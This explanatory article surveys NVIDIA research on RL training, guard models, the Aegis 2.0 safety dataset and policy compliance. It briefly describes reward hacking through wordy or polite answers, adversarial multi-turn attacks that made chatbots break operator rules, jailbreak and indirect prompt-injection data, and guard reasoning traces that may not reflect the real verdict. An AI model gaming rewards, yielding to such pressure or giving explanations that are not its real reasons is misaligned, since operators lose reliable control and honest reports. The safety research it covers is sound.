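### Scaling Up RL

Even with better ratings, a language model can learn to get higher scores from a reward model without improving its answers, for example by being polite or wordy. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used such checks to see how far long training could improve a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Sreedhar is listed tenth of 22 contributors, who also include Dong and Kuchaiev, but the list does not give individual roles.

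The training data covered math, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions with checkable requirements, such as writing three paragraphs. A math answer earned 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, while a program earned the share of tests it passed. The model usually wrote 16 answers to each problem. For an answer with reward *R*, the method calculated an advantage:

*A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group*

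Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The team left out problems where all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, because there was nothing to learn from comparing them.

Long runs of this kind tend to stall because the model settles on a narrow set of answers and stops exploring. To counter this, Liu and colleagues made it easier for unlikely words to gain probability and sampled answers with more randomness. They also added a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Other researchers had argued for dropping this penalty, but Liu's team found that it kept training stable when the starting model could already reason well.

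The penalty eventually hindered training because it kept pulling the improved model back toward an old copy. The team therefore replaced that reference copy with a recent version of the model from time to time and restarted the optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters. In one case, programming scores fell sharply when the first run continued unchanged, and a reset let them recover. The full training took eight runs and about 16,000 hours of GPU time.

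The paper reports average gains over the starting model of 14.7% in math, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Some figures in its detailed results are slightly higher, such as 15.7% for math. The puzzle gain overstates the improvement in reasoning, because the starting model often failed even simple arithmetic tasks by putting its answers in the wrong format. The trained model still made little progress on several harder kinds of puzzle. However, it was competitive with two models of the same size that specialized in math and programming.

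*BroRL* (2025) later explored scaling this training by sampling more answers for each problem instead of adding training steps.

### The Nemotron models

NVIDIA's main language models are called Nemotron. dblp lists Sreedhar as one of many co-authors on the reports for Nemotron-4 340B (2024) and Nemotron-H (2025), a model family that combines two network designs for efficiency. The listings do not include Sreedhar's role in either project.

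Two 2025 reports on the next generation of models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, list Sreedhar under "Posttraining". The second introduces the Nano, Super and Ultra models. Post-training is the work done after a model has learned from its initial body of text, and it includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The group has more than 70 members, so the credit shows Sreedhar's area of work but not a particular contribution. Kuchaiev is in the same group and also appears under "Leadership", while Parisien appears under "Evaluation, Safety and Release".

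Nano's training uses both checkable tasks and human preferences. After fine-tuning, NVIDIA trains the model on math, programming, tool use and other checkable tasks in the same run. NVIDIA found this more stable than training on one kind of task at a time, which often damaged other abilities. RLHF comes next, followed by another round of training on checkable tasks.

The reward model is now a version of Qwen3, a 235-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that NVIDIA trained partly on HelpSteer3. It reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring each one and ranking them. Nano generates 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. To reduce the number of comparisons to 16, NVIDIA arranges the responses in a ring and compares each with the next.

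Length was still a problem for Nano, whose reasoning traces (the text it writes before an answer) grew longer during RLHF even though the reward model scored only the answers. HelpSteer had addressed length through human ratings of verbosity. For Nano, NVIDIA instead adjusted the reward to favor responses that were shorter than others to the same prompt, with an optional bonus for the shortest if it was also among the best. This reduced verbosity by 30% during training without lowering accuracy.

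## Safety data and guard models that apply custom policies

Topic-following data taught models to respect one operator's limits. Guard models also need examples of harms that almost every operator wants to block, and companies could not freely use much of the data that existed in 2024. WildGuardMix, with 92,000 examples, used GPT-4 for 85% of its training portion, which restricted commercial use. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset without that restriction. The paper marks Shaona Ghosh, Prasoon Varshney and Sreedhar as equal primary contributors. Ghosh and Varshney, both at NVIDIA, had already produced the first Aegis dataset with Parisien and another colleague.

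### Aegis 2.0

The dataset sorts unsafe content into 12 core categories, such as violence, threats, privacy violations, and suicide and self-harm. If a harm fit none of these, annotators could describe it in their own words. The team later grouped these descriptions into nine finer categories, including malware, fraud and unauthorized advice. Annotators could also mark a conversation "needs caution", which lets each operator decide whether to block borderline cases.

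The prompts came from existing collections, some of which contain attempts to get around a model's safety training. Mistral 7B, an older model, wrote most of the responses. It often complied with harmful requests, so the team had Google's Gemma 2 27B write 5,200 refusals. The dataset has 34,248 samples, about half of them prompts alone and half prompts with responses.

Twelve annotators in the United States labeled the data, with at least three labels for each item, and they agreed about 74% of the time. They judged each conversation as a whole, so if a user asked for help with a crime and the chatbot declined, the conversation was unsafe even though the response was fine. For conversations the annotators had marked unsafe, three language models therefore voted on the response separately. Without these votes, a guard model's F1 on WildGuard's test responses dropped from above 0.75 to 0.51.

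The team used the data to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting guard model averaged 0.808 on outside tests, compared with 0.764 for Llama Guard 3, which Meta had built from the same base model. The WildGuard model averaged 0.828, but most of those tests resembled its training data. On the test portion of Aegis 2.0, which resembled the training data of NVIDIA's model, that model scored 0.868 on prompts and WildGuard scored 0.819.

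Ghosh and colleagues then added the topic-following conversations to the training data. The average on outside tests rose only to 0.816, and the gain came mostly from one dataset. This helped more with rules that the model had not seen in training. F1 rose from 0.895 to 0.941 on a new category for medical advice and from 0.699 to 0.772 on requests for explicit images, with smaller gains for financial and legal advice. A model wrote the test prompts for these categories, so they may be tidier than real users' prompts.

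### Training guard models to reason

A guard model that returns only a label doesn't show an operator how it applied the policy. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) studied guard models that write a reasoning trace before the label, and asked whether this also makes the label more accurate.

Neither WildGuardMix nor Aegis 2.0 contained reasoning traces. The team gave DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, each conversation with the list of harms and the correct labels, and asked it to explain the labels. The team checked 100 traces and found repetition, rambling and references to the supplied labels. They filtered out such traces with text rules and a judge model, and generated replacements.

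The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a trace followed by a verdict, and trained a comparison version on the labels alone. They tested the models on standard safety tests and two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail includes bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA covers settings where the usual rules may not apply, such as a film production that needs graphic descriptions. The table gives average F1 scores for models trained on WildGuardMix.

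| Training | Standard safety | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full traces | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Full traces, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| One-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Both modes, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Both modes, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

Reasoning helped little on standard safety and more on custom policies. Nearly all of the custom-policy gain came from CoSA, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. On DynaGuardrail, whose rules overlap more with the training data, F1 rose by only 0.005.

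Sreedhar and colleagues also concluded that reasoning models need much less data, because 5,000 examples did about as well as the full set. However, they compared the model trained on 5,000 examples with a label-only model trained on the full set, so 5,000 labels without reasoning traces might have been nearly enough too.

The full traces averaged 15 sentences, and writing them increased the time per item by 171%, from a base of 0.019 seconds. Cutting the traces to one sentence reduced that increase to 35%. This did not lower performance on standard safety, but it lost most of the gain on custom policies. Adding topic-following data recovered the lost gain, raising the one-sentence model's custom-policy score from 0.854 to 0.876.

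The last two rows of the table come from a single model. Half of its training examples included reasoning traces, and a marker in the prompt indicated which mode to use. An operator can therefore leave reasoning off for ordinary screening and turn it on for an unfamiliar policy.

Reinforcement learning of the kind used in *Scaling Up RL* lowered the average F1 by 1.1% compared with fine-tuning on traces alone.

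The team found a different pattern when it repeated the main experiments on Google's smaller Gemma 3 4B. Reasoning raised the standard safety score from 0.807 to 0.830, but the custom policy score only from 0.831 to 0.834. This matters because NVIDIA chose Gemma 3 4B for the guard models it later released.

### One policy, with and without reasoning

NVIDIA released Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B in November 2025 and cites *Safety Through Reasoning* as the paper behind it. The model combines the paper's most practical findings: one-sentence reasoning traces, topic-following data and a switch between modes. Its training set has about 36,000 samples.

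NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* gives the example of a made-up company, TechSupport Inc. The company's policy allows its chatbot to help with computers, printers and software, but not to give financial, medical or legal advice. A customer gets help connecting a printer to Wi-Fi, then asks which stocks to buy.

With reasoning on, the guard model first writes that stock recommendations fall outside the allowed topics and that the policy forbids financial advice, then labels the message "harmful". With reasoning off, it returns only a label. "Harmful" here means that the message breaks the operator's rules, even though asking for a stock tip is not dangerous.

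In NVIDIA's tests, turning reasoning on slightly raised the average F1 on custom policies, from 0.857 to 0.868, and slightly lowered it on standard safety, from 0.848 to 0.842. NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, a guide to using the model with NeMo Guardrails, accordingly recommends reasoning for complex or new policies and the faster mode without reasoning for standard ones. Operators can change modes with one setting and rewrite the policy without retraining the model. The guide's sample code treats a message as safe if it cannot parse the guard model's answer, which matters for operators who want to use their own label format.

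### The Pluralistic Behavior Suite

A guard model would be less necessary if chatbots reliably followed the policies in their own instructions. In *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots do so. Varshney and Sreedhar contributed equally to the project.

The team picked 30 industries from a US government list and had GPT-4.1 devise ten uses for a chatbot in each, giving 300 policies. The rules depend on who will use the chatbot. In legal services, for instance, a public assistant may explain court procedures but must not give legal advice, while a research tool for lawyers has more freedom. The team kept only prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation, which left 1,100 rules. A rule allowing medical advice with a doctor's authorization would not qualify, because a judge could not tell from the conversation whether the doctor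 agreed.

GPT-4.1 also judged the chatbots' responses on a scale from 1 to 5, and the table counts only clear violations, which scored 5. In the middle column, a forbidden request follows a few permitted ones. In the last column, a group of models tried to make the chatbot break a rule.

| Chatbot | Single request | After permitted requests | Adversarial conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
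| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |

Longer conversations alone did little harm, except with Llama 3.1 8B. The failures came from sustained pressure. In the last column, a rule counts as broken if any of up to five attempts succeeded, with up to seven turns in each, so the column does not show the chance that any one hostile conversation succeeds.

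The judge, GPT-4.1, was also imperfect. On a small sample of GPT-4o's adversarial conversations, two people agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.73), but agreement with GPT-4.1 was only 0.51. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between ordinary and adversarial use is too large for judging errors to explain easily. The chatbots tested are also now old.

When Varshney and colleagues left the policies out of the chatbots' instructions and sent single forbidden requests, between 10% and 19% of the responses clearly broke the rules. An ordinary content-safety model flagged no more than 0.4% of the responses as unsafe. An education chatbot that edits a student's essay, for example, may break a school's rules without producing anything unsafe. They did not test whether a guard model given the policy would have caught these violations.

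In 2026, Sreedhar also updated an NVIDIA dataset on Hugging Face for training AI agents to resist indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to try to take control of an agent.

### Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety

In June 2026, NVIDIA combined its separate guard models for images and for custom policies in Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. The model has 4 billion parameters and checks a prompt, an optional image and an optional response together. Its training covered 12 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish. The default categories come from Aegis 2.0, plus economic harm, and some of the policy examples come from CantTalkAboutThis.

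A custom policy can also loosen the default rules. In an example from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), a user asks about supplements for lowering cholesterol. The request would be labeled unsafe under the default policy, but the operator's policy allows general health advice, so the model labels it safe.

Singh and colleagues compared the model with the best available alternative for each task. The scores are again average F1.

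| Task | Nemotron 3.5 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with images and text | 0.81 | 0.68 (Gemma 3 4B) |
| Text prompts | 0.85 | 0.89 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Text responses | 0.83 | 0.86 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Prompts in several languages | 0.854 | 0.853 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Responses in several languages | 0.847 | 0.817 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Prompts under custom policies | 0.85 | 0.83 (Granite Guardian 3.3) |

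Nemotron 3.5's clearest gain is on images, though the best alternative there was the general-purpose model NVIDIA built it from. On one of the two image tests, Nemotron 3.5 still classified only 55% of the prompts correctly. On English text alone, Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard scored higher. Nemotron 3.5's advantage is that one small model covers all of these tasks. It is also fast, checking an image with text in 76 milliseconds, compared with 118 for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

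Singh and colleagues identify documents as the main source of false alarms. The model wrongly flagged 6% of harmless forms and scanned pages, compared with 3% of a mixed set of academic questions with images and 0.1% of science diagrams. Documents can look like private information, and the training data already included harmless ones to reduce this error. A bank or insurer whose customers upload many forms would notice a 6% error rate.

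### The dispute over reasoning

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, June 2026) challenged the idea that guard models benefit from reasoning. Earlier comparisons had often changed the model, the data and the training method at the same time. Na trained the same small Llama model on the same 127,465 examples, once with reasoning traces and once with labels alone. Average F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

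Na also built LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that labels a message in a single step. It scored 82.90, slightly above a released reasoning guard with about three times as many parameters, and used roughly a hundredth of the computation. When the guards could block only 1% of harmless messages, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

The proposed explanation is that the guard's verdict is usually fixed before it writes the trace. When Na had the reasoning guard write new traces for the same messages, the majority verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. Measurements of the model's internal state also showed that its confidence in the verdict was almost the same early in the trace as at the end. The training method may encourage this, since in *Safety Through Reasoning*, too, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its traces to justify labels it already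 had.

Na's experiment covers standard moderation on English-language benchmarks, where a guard checks text against familiar harms. The two sides report similar results on that task. Sreedhar and colleagues found a gain of only 0.009 with Llama 3.1 8B, and their model trained in both modes did equally well with reasoning on or off. The two sides still disagree on whether training on traces improves the labels at all, but their different base models and data may explain this.

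The stronger argument for reasoning concerns custom policies. Na did not test these, but expects that reasoning could help with policies that combine several rules or require several steps. NVIDIA's evidence is mixed. The gain from reasoning was 0.033 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.003 in the Gemma experiment and 0.011 in the first released 4B model. Singh and colleagues found no consistent improvement with Nemotron 3.5. Reasoning raised its F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 on a game development policy but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on a film production policy. An operator would have to test both modes on its own policy to know which is more accurate.

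Singh and colleagues therefore recommend direct labels for live screening and reasoning for audits and policy review, where a person needs to see why the model blocked something. Na agrees that explanations are useful for audits and suggests producing them only on request. But if the model usually reaches its verdict before it writes the explanation, the explanation may not give the real reason. An auditor could use it to spot a misread rule, but should not treat it as a record of how the model decided.
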